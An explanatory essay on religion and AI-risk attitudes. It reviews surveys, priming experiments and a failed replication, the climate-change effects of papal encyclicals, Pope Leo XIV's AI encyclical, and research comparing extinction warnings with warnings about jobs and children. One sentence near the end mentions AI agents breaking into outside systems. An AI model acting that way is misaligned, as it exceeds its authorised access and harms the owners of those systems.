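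Some Christians must both trust AI and worry about it. If 48% would trust it with their spiritual growth and 83% worry that it will misinterpret scripture, at least 31% do both. Practising Christians trusted AI more than non-practising Christians in nearly every area, but a separate survey found that only 12% of Protestant pastors would trust it with spiritual growth. Barna produced the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. The comparison between practising and non-practising Christians doesn't account for differences in age or education.

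Zheng, Law and colleagues, in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found something similar when they asked about behaviour. They surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds in 2025, balancing the samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. More than half were Christian, and about a quarter to a third were atheists or agnostics. Participants rated how religious they were and reported how often they prayed, attended services and asked an AI chatbot for moral advice. Those who rated themselves more religious were more open to getting moral advice from AI, as were those who prayed and attended services more often.

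The researchers tested several explanations, including intellectual humility, belief in objective moral truth and a tendency to see chatbots as human. Most of the link was accounted for by religious people asking for moral advice more often in general, from all sorts of sources, including AI. They also gave AI somewhat more authority on moral questions, which explained a smaller part.

This makes sense, because people who take their doubts to a priest or a prayer group are already in the habit of asking. But the questionnaire may explain part of the result. People answered questions about AI and the 13 other sources on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". Some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question is, and that alone would make the answers look related.

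### How the same person can do both

*God or the Machine?* measured anxiety and threat, while Zheng and colleagues measured how people use a product, so religious people could score higher on both. For example, a devout woman might find a chatbot useful for deciding whether to forgive her brother, but dread what chatbots will do to other people in her church. Eriksson and colleagues' survey of 100 uses and treatments of AI also found that people judge one use very differently from another.

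The same split appears in attitudes to climate change. Shin (2015), in *God Will Take Care of It*, surveyed 238 Americans and controlled for their politics. More religious respondents had weaker belief that humans cause climate change (r = −.19) but stronger intentions to do something about it (r = .14). Both correlations are small, but asking only one of the two questions would have given a misleading picture of religious people's views on the environment.

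None of these AI surveys measured concern about human extinction separately. The Christians in Barna's survey worried about scripture, pastors and faith, and a warning that AI might kill everyone could seem to them like a different subject. Someone who already fears that AI will take God's place may be more willing to believe it is dangerous in other ways, but the surveys don't show whether this happens.

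Familiarity may also weaken the objection to playing God. Zheng and colleagues cite 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. Waytz and Young's studies suggest that people object most to powers humans have not used before. If so, a chatbot that helps with homework may already seem less like playing God than it did in 2019, though a superintelligence would still be a new power.

### Reminders of God and a failed replication

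All the surveys so far compare people who already differ in their beliefs. God salience experiments test how thinking about God affects people's judgment by reminding some participants of God and not others. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight of these experiments, with 2,462 participants in total. People who had God in mind were more willing to consider recommendations from AI and relied less on those from humans. The recommendations covered entertainment, food, mutual funds and dental procedures.

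Their explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and so makes human advisers somewhat less appealing. They also considered whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the same way as God, but found no support for that. They found a matching pattern in the use of robo-advisers, which are automated services that manage investments, among 53,563 people in 21 countries. This is only a correlation, and countries differ in many ways besides religion.

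Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely replicated the five original experiments that were run online. None produced a statistically significant effect. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a replication database, lists effects of r = .03, .02, .03 and .00 for four of the five. An r of .03 is about a d of 0.06, well under the 0.2 that counts as small.

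The replication covered the first experiment, two of the four that varied the kind of recommendation, one of the two that tested feelings of smallness, and the one about mystery. It left out the three experiments that were not run online and the data on robo-advisers, so the original finding could still be true in some settings. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't know why the published effects did not replicate. They conclude only that the evidence is "less compelling" than it had seemed.

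Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, argued that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions meant to remind them of God, and on their existing attitudes to AI. Both suggestions are reasonable, since people who skip the task haven't been thinking about God, and attitudes to AI may well have changed between the two sets of experiments. But neither can easily be used to defend the finding. Researchers who look only at the participants who followed instructions lose the benefit of random assignment, because those participants may differ from the ones who didn't. An effect that depends on so much cooperation would also be of little use in preaching or advertising.

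Another well-known effect of thinking about God has also failed to replicate. Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported in 2015 that reminders of God make people take more risks, with significant results in all nine of their studies. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* repeated two of those studies with 1,104 people and found no effect. The original claim matters here because people who felt safer with God in mind might also have been more willing to take risks with a dangerous technology.

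There is no good evidence that merely mentioning God makes people more accepting of AI, and no sign in these experiments that it makes them more cautious. This is not very surprising, because a reminder of God doesn't tell people what God wants them to do about AI, as a religious frame would. Another reason is that Karataş and Cutright studied dental advice and films rather than dangers.

### When God is in charge of the future

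Experiments on climate change have tested religious messages with more content. Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman, told voters in 2017 that he believed in a creator and that "if there's a real problem, he can take care of it". John Kane and Samuel Perry tested the effect of such messages in *Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat* (2024), beginning with a survey of 5,321 Americans. People who agreed that God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth were less concerned about climate change, even after the researchers controlled for their politics and other religious characteristics.

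They then ran an experiment with 3,333 Americans. One group read an invented article in which religious scholars agreed that God, not humanity, controls Earth's future. Another group read an almost identical article in which the scholars agreed that humanity, not God, controls it. A control group read nothing. Compared with people who read that humans are in control, those who read that God is in control

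- were less likely to see climate change as a major problem or crisis,
- were less likely to think that it called for new policies, and
- were less likely to ask for information from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American agency that studies the climate.

The request for information is the most striking of the three because it is an action rather than a stated opinion, and framing experiments rarely change what people do.

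Kane and Perry titled their account of the study *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, but they report that the message about human control had the stronger effect. Most of the gap between the two groups came from people who grew more concerned after reading that humans are responsible, and less of it came from people who were reassured by reading that God is in control.

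That account describes the effects as significant but doesn't give their sizes. They could be small, because with about 1,100 people in each group, a simple comparison would usually detect an effect as small as d = 0.12. The articles also cited a consensus of religious scholars, so part of the effect may be due to who was cited.

Shin's thesis gives a rough idea of how large such effects might be. She asked 231 Americans to read one of two articles about physics and God. In one, God had adjusted the laws of nature over time and might do so again. In the other, God had fixed the laws at the beginning and could not interfere without destroying the universe. Neither article mentioned the climate. The table compares people who read about an intervening God with the others, using Cohen's d calculated from her averages and test results.

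| Measure | Difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that God intervenes | +0.32 | Yes |
| Seeing environmental behaviour as a moral matter | −0.27 | Yes, narrowly |
| Valuing nature for its own sake | −0.26 | Marginal |
| Intention to act against climate change | −0.14 | No |
| Belief in climate change | −0.13 | No |

All the environmental measures moved in the expected direction, but only one change was statistically significant. With about 115 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 standard deviations or more, so these estimates are very uncertain. There was no neutral article for comparison, so it is also possible that reading about a God who can't intervene made people feel more responsible, which would fit what Kane and Perry later found.

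### When God gives people a duty

Religious ideas other than belief in God's power also bear on how people view the environment. Many Christians believe in stewardship, the idea that God has told people to look after the Earth, while others believe in dominion, the idea that God has given people the Earth to use as they please. Christians can cite the book of Genesis in support of either view.

In one experiment in *Green as the gospel*, Faith Shin and Jesse Preston had 588 people read an article that used Bible passages to support stewardship, one that used them to support dominion, or one about something else. Religious participants who read about stewardship became more concerned about climate change than those who read either of the other articles. According to the University of Illinois, where Shin was studying, the dominion article did not lower people's moral concern in the same way.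 Preston took this as a hopeful sign that religious messages can do more to raise concern than to reduce it.

In a second experiment, with 498 people, the effect of Pope Francis's environmental encyclical depended on what readers thought of him. The published summaries of both experiments give no effect sizes, so they don't show whether a message about stewardship works better than one about human control.

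In both sets of experiments, messages that gave people responsibility for the Earth changed their views more than messages that took it away, whether that responsibility came from God or from the lack of anyone else to deal with the problem. Perhaps people who already believe that God is in control, or that the Earth is theirs to use, learn nothing from reading it again. Messages about duty may also work better because they give people something to do, while messages about God's power only excuse them from acting.

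Other research suggests that religious beliefs have less influence than these experiments imply. In *Divine Attribution?*, Djupe and Burge (2023) reanalysed a 2012 survey and found that the effect of religious beliefs on climate attitudes depended on people's secular beliefs. They also found, from an experiment within the survey, that answers about dominion were unstable, and concluded that earlier reports of religious effects were "not wrong, but overstated". In *Towards a psychology of religion and the environment*, Preston and Baimel (2020) describe the evidence as inconsistent and argue that different features of religion can affect environmental beliefs in different ways.

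### Religious messages about AI risk

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with AI as the subject, so the table is partly speculative. The wordings are illustrations.

| Religious idea | What a speaker might say about AI | Closest evidence | Likely effect on concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providence | God will not let a machine end the human story | Climate change: articles about divine control or an intervening God | Lower, perhaps slightly |
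| Stewardship | God will hold us responsible for what we make and whom it hurts | Climate change: Bible passages about caring for the Earth | Higher among believers |
| Dominion | God gave us minds so that we could build such things | Climate change: Bible passages about ruling the Earth | Little or none |
| Playing God | The people who build superintelligence are claiming a power that belongs to God | Science in general: correlations, and one experiment in which examples of playing God made people more tolerant | Unclear |

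Providence is the idea that carries over most easily to AI. If God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth, he presumably would not allow them to destroy themselves with AI either. A believer could accept every technical argument about a superintelligence with the wrong goals and still not be alarmed, because she trusts God to stop it. More technical detail won't persuade her. A speaker who shares her faith might do better to argue that God's protection doesn't excuse people from acting, since believers also lock their doors and vaccinate their children.

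Kane and Perry's message about human control had the strongest effect in their experiment, but it is hard to adapt to AI. The climate doesn't resist repair, whereas the technical argument about AI is that humans might lose control of it. Telling people that humans are in control of AI could therefore reassure them. The message would have to say that humans can now decide whether to build a system they might lose control of. It would also need a different tone for believers, many of whom would reject any statement that God is not in control.

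The idea of stewardship also has to be adapted to apply to AI. Christians who care for the Earth as God's creation have a reason to protect forests and rivers, but people made AI, so a duty to look after it is much less obvious. The duty would have to be to protect the people AI might harm, or to take responsibility for making something dangerous. Many believers would find that just as natural, but Shin and Preston did not test it.

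Shin also tested whether a frightening warning might backfire by leading people to take comfort in the idea that God will step in. She gave 224 Americans either an alarming article about climate change or a cheerful one about solar energy, then asked how strongly they believed that God intervenes in the world. The two groups' average answers were almost the same (3.05 and 3.10). Those who read the alarming article were more inclined to see the environment as a moral issue (d = 0.29) and more willing to act (d = 0.27).

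## What happens when religious leaders deliver the warning?

The experiments on divine control and stewardship varied the content of a religious message. Churchgoers may also respond to who delivers it, especially if it is the pope. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) to AI in May 2026, but no published study appears to have measured its effect on public opinion. Researchers know much more about the effect of Pope Francis's June 2015 encyclical on climate change, *Laudato si'*, which described climate action as a moral duty and stressed the harm to the world's poor. Several teams surveyed Americans before and after it came out.

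### A modest rise in concern

Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed between 900 and 1,000 Americans in the spring of 2015, then surveyed the same people again in October, shortly after Pope Francis visited the United States. The table combines figures from Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* and Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015).

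| Belief | Group | Spring 2015 | October 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | All Americans | 62% | 66% |
| Global warming is happening | Catholics | 64% | 74% |
| Certain that it is happening | Catholics | 31% | 44% |

Catholics make up about a fifth of American adults, so if the national figure rose by only four points, the figure for non-Catholics must have risen by two or three.

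*The Francis Effect* (2015), a report from George Mason University's Center for Climate Change Communication, concluded that Pope Francis had contributed to the change. Among participants, one in three Catholics and one in six Americans said he had influenced their views of global warming, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Most of those Catholics reported only a slight influence. Of all Catholics, 23% said he had influenced them a little, 6% some and 6% a lot.

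People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and the survey had no control group. Climate change was also in the news that year for other reasons, including preparations for the Paris climate conference. In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) therefore compared Catholics who go to church every week with other people in the same panel. They expected these Catholics to hear more about the encyclical and take it more seriously, while other climate news would reach everyone. Any extra change among these Catholics would then probably be due to Francis.

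Catholics who attended church weekly became more supportive of action than everyone else (p < .05). They also became more likely to see global warming as a religious issue (p = .067), and the doubters among them became more certain that it was happening (p = .079), but neither result meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The encyclical had little effect on beliefs about warming among Catholics as a whole. That is hard to reconcile with the ten-point rise in the table, although the two analyses measured belief differently. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy may also have underestimated the effect, because their comparison group had heard about the encyclical too.

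Francis made a factual claim, that scientists agree the climate is warming, and a moral claim, that Christians have a duty to protect the Earth. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy found that people who became more certain of the facts also became more supportive of action. Coming to see warming as a religious issue was much more weakly associated with support. These are only correlations between changes in people's views, and the question about religion was crude, allowing only "no", "a minor issue" or "a major issue". Someone could feel a strong duty to the poor without calling climate change a religious issue. Still, the findings suggest that a pope who wants support for AI laws might achieve more by convincing people that the danger is real than that it is a matter of faith.

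Francis may have moved some people to act. Myers, Roser‐Renouf and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*, analysed the same panel and found that people who had heard more of his message took more action, but only if they were already concerned about climate change. Each one-unit rise in concern multiplied the odds of having rewarded a company for its climate record by about 1.6 among people who had heard little of his message, and by about 2.6 among people who had heard a lot. Willingness to join a campaign followed a similar pattern. There was no significant effect on contacting a government official, which takes more effort.

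Myers and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they had heard and done, and some people give high answers to every question. They also note that support for national climate policies changed little among the public as a whole.

### Some conservatives lowered their opinion of the Pope

Republican politicians offered conservative Catholics a way to respect Francis while ignoring his advice. Jeb Bush, a Catholic running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from his pope. Rick Santorum, a Catholic former senator, recommended "leaving science to scientists".

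Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, examined whether ordinary conservatives reacted in the same way. Interviewers telephoned 1,381 Americans in the week before the encyclical and 1,374 in the two weeks after it. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. After controls for politics, media use and other characteristics, people who knew about the encyclical were on average no more concerned than people who did not.

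Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how credible Francis was on moral obligations to address climate change. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical rated him lower than those who did not, while liberal Catholics who knew about it rated him higher. Li and colleagues suggest that conservative Catholics who can't agree with both their pope and their party can resolve the conflict by keeping their opinion of climate change and deciding that the pope doesn't know enough about it.

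Catholic loyalty may have softened this reaction. The signs of the published coefficients imply that knowing about the encyclical widened the political split over Francis's credibility less among Catholics than among non-Catholics. Follow-up interviews also suggested that conservative Catholics were less willing than other conservatives to downgrade his credibility.

The differences were small, and the encyclical may not have caused them. People with strong views on the climate follow news about it, so they were more likely to hear of the encyclical. Li and colleagues checked this by interviewing 602 people before and after it. The 175 who learned of the encyclical between interviews did not become significantly more polarized about the climate. But conservatives again tended to keep their beliefs and lower their rating of Francis. There is therefore better evidence that he damaged his standing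 with conservatives than that he hardened their views on climate change.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals* describes a study of the same 602 people by Asheley Landrum and her colleagues. They found that the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. People who knew about the encyclical tended to find Francis more credible, and this was linked to greater concern, but mainly among liberals. Landrum said that the Pope had "excited his base".

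Timing may explain why these results are less encouraging than those from Yale and George Mason. The telephone interviews ended two weeks after the encyclical was published, while conservative commentators were still attacking it. The October survey came after months of further coverage and a papal visit.

### News stories with and without the Pope

In a national experiment, researchers briefly showed Pope Francis to some of 1,212 American adults and then asked them all about climate change. Those who saw him were more likely than the others to call it a moral issue, especially if they were Republicans. Democrats who saw him felt more personally responsible for causing climate change and for reducing it. The effects were stronger among people who already knew Francis's views, perhaps because seeing him reminded them of his message. But 44% of participants knew nothing about his views, and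 people who consider climate change a moral issue may still not support a law to address it.

Republicans' response here differs from the backlash that Li and colleagues reported. This may be because people in an experiment encounter the Pope's message without also hearing radio hosts call him a Marxist, as some did in 2015.

In *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, Myrick and Comfort (2019) gave 415 people a news story about climate change or poverty, with or without Pope Francis in it. Political independents had more negative attitudes and weaker intentions to act when he appeared. Among Catholics, Democrats supported climate policy more strongly when he appeared, and independents supported it less strongly.

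The findings about Catholics could easily be due to chance. If a fifth of the sample was Catholic, as in the population, there were only about 80 Catholics, divided among several political groups and four stories. The result for independents is more worrying for campaigners, because independents are often the people they most need to persuade.

### What Christians think other Christians believe

Christians may also take their views from fellow believers instead of a leader. In *A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians*, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,544 Americans and found that Christians named "protecting God's creation" as a top reason for wanting to reduce global warming. They then tested a stewardship message on Christians in two experiments, the second preregistered, with 1,620 participants in total. The message strengthened environmental and climate beliefs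 in both experiments.

Earlier experiments had shown that a stewardship message can raise concern among religious people. Goldberg and colleagues also asked participants about other Christians. People who read the message came to think that more Christians cared about protecting the environment, which statistically accounted for part of the change in their own beliefs. Coming to see environmental protection as a moral and religious issue accounted for the rest.

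American Christians underestimate how many of their clergy accept that humans contribute to climate change. ICPSR's *Climate change beliefs among Christian religious leaders and their congregations* (2025) describes research by Syropoulos and Sparkman, who used a national survey of 1,600 clergy. Nearly 90% of Christian leaders accepted that humans contribute to climate change, but about half had never mentioned it to their congregations. Only a quarter had spoken about it more than once or twice, according to the researchers' account in the National Catholic Reporter. Churchgoers thought that about half of Christian leaders denied human-caused climate change, when only about one in ten did. Syropoulos and Sparkman concluded that telling congregations what their leaders believe can help to open a discussion.

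A campaigner could try the same method on AI by publishing a survey of pastors' views, but this would work only if the pastors shared the campaigner's concern. Many pastors distrust AI as a spiritual adviser, but nobody appears to have asked a national sample of clergy whether they worry about AI causing human extinction.

### Authority, identity or news coverage?

Francis could have influenced Americans in at least three ways, and each would affect different people.

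| Explanation | Who should change most | Evidence from climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: people defer to the pope | Practising Catholics, when they know the message is his | Weekly churchgoing Catholics became more supportive of action than other people |
| Shared identity: people follow their own group | Christians who learn that fellow believers care, whoever tells them | A stewardship message changed what Christians thought other Christians believed, as well as their own beliefs |
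| Media attention: people hear about the subject more often | Anyone who follows the news | 56% of Catholics had heard Francis's views through the media, and 18% had heard them discussed in church |

Two findings count against authority as the explanation for the change among churchgoing Catholics. Before the encyclical, these Catholics did not trust Francis on global warming significantly more than other people did (2.83 against 2.53 on a four-point scale). Fewer than two in five heard about the encyclical from their priest in the first month, according to *New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical on climate change* (2015).

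Shared identity can explain why opinions moved in both directions. A Catholic who learns that her parish cares about the climate has a reason to care too, while a Catholic whose friends are mostly Republicans has a reason to discount the Pope. Media attention explains why some non-Catholics changed their minds, but it can't easily explain why churchgoing Catholics changed theirs more, unless they follow news about the Pope more closely.

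An experiment could separate the effects of authority, shared identity and simply hearing about the subject. Researchers could give different groups of Catholics the same warning, attributed to the Pope, to an ordinary parishioner or to no one, and give a fourth group nothing to read. If authority matters, the Pope's version should work best. If shared identity matters, the parishioner's version should work better than the anonymous one. If people only need to hear about the subject, all three versions should work equally well, and better than no warning.

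### Pope Leo's warnings about AI

Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), subtitled *On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 25 May 2026. He argued from human dignity and the common good, writing that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (quoted in Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed*, 2026). He welcomed technology that relieves suffering and did not oppose the use of AI, but he called for robust regulation and slower development.

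People who don't believe in God can still accept much of the moral content of these religious arguments. A secular reader, for example, doesn't have to believe that God made people to agree that AI should serve them. Arguments like these, about protecting people from harm, also seem to reach both liberals and conservatives.

Leo's statement that humanity must never be "surpassed" is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it rules out even superintelligence that researchers could prove safe. That would make it an objection on principle, like those psychologists have found among opponents of AI art and AI companions. But Leo may have meant that no machine should count for more than a person, in which case a very capable machine would be acceptable as long as people did not value it above one another.

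By September 2026 Americans were arguing about whether to pause AI development. Wysocki (2026) pointed out in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that Leo had been talking about a pause long before then. On 28 September, as Leo flew home from France, reporters asked him what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" by his opponents.

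Pope Leo answered that the fears were not "fake news", according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He said he was not panicking and slept at night, but he thought people should take seriously "the concerns raised by many of the experts". He wanted political leaders, AI companies and civic organisations to discuss what was happening and what might come next.

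On the plane, Leo was vouching for other people's knowledge, whereas his line about replacing humanity rests on his own moral teaching. If Schonfeld and Winter-Levy are right about Francis, the remark on the plane could build more support for AI laws, because it supports the factual claim that the danger is real. It might also give him limited protection from the complaint that popes should leave science to scientists, though Francis heard that complaint even after citing scientists.

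### Who welcomed the encyclical

The American Catholic hierarchy praised Pope Leo XIV's encyclical. In the USCCB's *Archbishop Coakley Welcomes Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, Archbishop Paul Coakley, president of the bishops' conference, called it a powerful reminder that "no technology can replace a child of God".

Some lay Catholics showed their enthusiasm less formally. One woman posted an Instagram video of herself and a friend drinking margaritas while they studied printed pages of the encyclical, and it got more than 3 million views, according to WTTW News' *‘Love My Woke Pope’*. The number of views doesn't show how many people agreed with Leo, or how many had agreed with him already.

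Leo also tried to reach the industry. He launched the encyclical in person, which was unusual, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, joined him. The response in Silicon Valley was strong enough that the theologian Anna Rowlands discussed it on a podcast in June, introduced in America Magazine's *Why Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical is resonating with tech leaders* (2026). In *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, McLellan (2026) reported that endorsements were still arriving three months after publication.

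Endorsements like these are weak evidence that Leo persuaded anyone. Anthropic and several other AI companies have called for a slowdown, so they had their own reasons to welcome a pope who agreed with them. Appearing with an AI company's co-founder could also make Leo seem better informed to some people and less independent to others.

Members of Trump's cabinet had mixed reactions to Pope Leo's warning about AI, and Leo later openly disagreed with the president. The two had already clashed in April over the war in Iran, and Leo had criticised the administration's treatment of migrants. A Republican Catholic may therefore see the warning as part of a quarrel between the Pope and the president.

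This resembles the position of conservative Catholics in 2015, but the conflict is probably milder for now. Before *Laudato si'*, 62% of Catholic Democrats but only 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that humans were causing climate change. Support for regulating AI, by contrast, is strong in both parties. Leo is also popular on both sides. Hertzler-McCain (2026) reports in *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds* that 78% of American Catholics view him favourably and 12% unfavourably. The favourable share was 84% among Catholics who lean Democratic and 72% among those who lean Republican.

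That goodwill could shrink. Catholic Culture's *Most US Catholics view Pope favorably* reports that the overall figure among Catholics had been 84% a year earlier. If Republican leaders make hostility to AI regulation a test of loyalty, as they did with climate policy, conservative Catholics may again change their opinion of the Pope rather than of the issue.

### Has opinion on AI changed?

No published poll appears to have asked people the same questions about AI before and after the encyclical. The pollster YouGov surveyed Americans for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, within a week of the encyclical's release. Sixty-five percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to OSV News' *Pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical*. A single survey can't show whether that figure had gone up.

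The same poll found that 61% agreed with a statement about AI attributed to Leo, the Catholic Review reported. In the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, 60% of voters agreed with a different statement by Leo without knowing who had made it. Because the statements and samples differed, comparing these results can't show whether Leo's name affects agreement.

Many Catholics may have agreed with Leo's warning before he wrote it. In March 2026 ACS Technologies, a company that sells church-management software, surveyed 1,500 Americans, of whom 21% were Catholic. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) presents the results as a sign that many Catholics already thought AI should serve people and not replace them. The company has a commercial interest in finding that Catholics accept AI as a tool for ministry.

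That survey could have served as a baseline, but only for detecting a large change. Its sample of about 315 Catholics has a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points. If the company repeated the survey with 315 different Catholics, the margin of error for the difference between the two results would be about 8 points. The comparison would probably detect a rise as large as the ten-point one among Catholics in 2015, but it could miss a five-point rise.

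Even a clear rise after May would have several possible causes. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*, reports that polls in September showed widespread concern among voters about AI and data-centre construction, although economic issues still mattered more to them. By then Americans had also heard about AI agents breaking into outside systems, and people in both parties were worried about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. To isolate the Pope's influence, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare churchgoing Catholics with others, as Schonfeld and Winter-Levy did.

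### Other religious leaders

Protestants do not accept the pope's authority, so an evangelical who hears his warning has to judge it on other grounds. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez issued their own warning in an open letter, urging Trump to develop useful AI tools quickly, but not autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody can control. Both men had advised or supported Trump, which could help persuade conservative evangelicals, who could agree with them without siding with his opponents. Nobody appears to have tested whether the letter changed any minds.

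There is even less research on leaders outside Christianity, and the closest survey is about climate change. *Muslim religious leaders' views of climate change* (Bowen, Pędziwiatr and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2018 survey of 150 imams, teachers and other Muslim leaders from 29 countries. Of these leaders, 84% agreed that Muslim leaders should do more about the climate, and 53% thought climate change would possibly or very likely end human existence.

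The researchers recruited participants through Muslim organisations and personal contacts, so these percentages don't represent Muslim leaders in general. But they show that a religious leader can believe in an all-powerful God and still take human extinction seriously.

### An outsider borrows the Antichrist

Peter Thiel has used the Antichrist to attack people who warn about AI. In an online forum popular with people concerned about AI risk, a self-described agnostic who had grown up Christian proposed using the same figure to spread the warning. He thought that Christians who saw AI with the wrong goals as the Antichrist would support regulation and resist falling in love with chatbots. To make the point, he had built a chatbot that claimed to be Jesus, and he hoped the Vatican would tell priests to beware of such systems.

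Several Christians replied that the plan would fail. One said the plan would have made them less likely to take AI risk seriously, because anyone can claim to be Jesus and the argument sounded like a conspiracy theory. This reader thought many evangelicals had seen such claims in their own communities and learned to distrust them. The reader also objected that manipulating religious beliefs one doesn't share is dishonest.

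Another Christian said the story did not match what Christians who think a lot about the end times often expect, which is a battle between God and a very personal Satan. To them, a killer AI would seem more like a giant meteor. A third reply was that most people, including Christians, did not see superhuman AI as a credible threat, so they were unlikely to accept it as a candidate for the Antichrist.

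One commenter was less hostile, agreeing that raising awareness of AI risk in the major religions was important and noting how many evangelicals there are in the world, but doubted that talk of the Antichrist would appeal to other Christians. The man who made the proposal thanked his critics and said he would seriously consider giving it up.

A handful of forum users can't show how Christians in general would react, especially since most Christians don't read about AI risk for pleasure. But their objections suggest three things a campaigner could test before using religious language: whether the audience believes the danger is real, whether the story fits its existing beliefs, and whether it thinks the speaker is sincere.

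## Do warnings of extinction persuade better than warnings of everyday harm?

One of the Christians who rejected the Antichrist plan argued that most people did not see superhuman AI as a credible threat, an objection that applies to any audience. Campaigners can try to make extinction believable. They can also talk about lost jobs and harm to children, which people already find believable, and hope that the rules people demand will also help prevent a catastrophe.

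A warning of extinction is a frame, even without the divine judgment of a religious apocalypse. People who use it emphasize one possible consequence of AI and usually recommend slowing or stopping development. The studies that compare it with other frames are about AI risk itself, so they are more direct evidence than experiments on climate change or hiring algorithms, but none of them set out to test religious language.

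### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI risk would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects). Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each.

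This method, called maximum difference scaling, gives a message a high score if people often pick it as the best and rarely as the worst. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk had the lowest. The three messages about children got similar scores, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants.

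Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. People picked the other mental-health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

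The scores compare the messages only with one another. The study had no control group that read nothing, so it has no effect size like Cohen's d, and the top-ranked message may have persuaded nobody. The researchers also did not check whether anyone signed a petition. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action, because many saw retraining as their own responsibility. Messages about jobs may therefore prompt less action than their score suggests.

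The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which campaign or advise on public issues. They have no obvious motive for wanting extinction messages to prove less persuasive, since they fear extinction and write that early warnings of it moved them to act. But they also want campaigners to adopt a strategy of mobilizing people over everyday harms, then directing that energy towards safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could reduce catastrophic risks as well. They accept that such a campaign might achieve only superficial measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

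### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction warnings perform poorly. They call their use of these theories "inferential", because no experiment has tested them on AI.

One possible explanation for why extinction warnings persuade less is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded that they will die defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to what they already believe. But messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and they did better than extinction warnings. So did messages about children, even though focus-group participants repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

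The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles ten times becomes about a thousand times larger, and even highly educated people tend to guess too low. This could explain why scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself seem unrealistic to people. It explains less well how they respond to a short message about extinction, which doesn't require them to estimate a growth rate.

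The third is that people engage most with information they can relate to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming dependent on a chatbot, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This fits the ranking better, though not perfectly. Messages about children came second among people without children, and participants over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about both children and jobs, though many of these participants must have been retired. Perhaps a danger has to be easy to picture to engage people, but doesn't have to threaten them personally.

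The 1983 television film *The Day After* showed mass death in a nuclear war and still influenced the public, which is hard to reconcile with these explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract to the film's viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a reasonable defence of the third explanation, but it further weakens the first.

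An experiment on stories about AI risks also suggests that people worry more when the danger is easy to picture. Researchers had 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read one of several stories. All the stories raised concern, but those with identifiable victims raised it more than those with statistics. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference in concern. Warnings of extinction usually don't identify individual victims.

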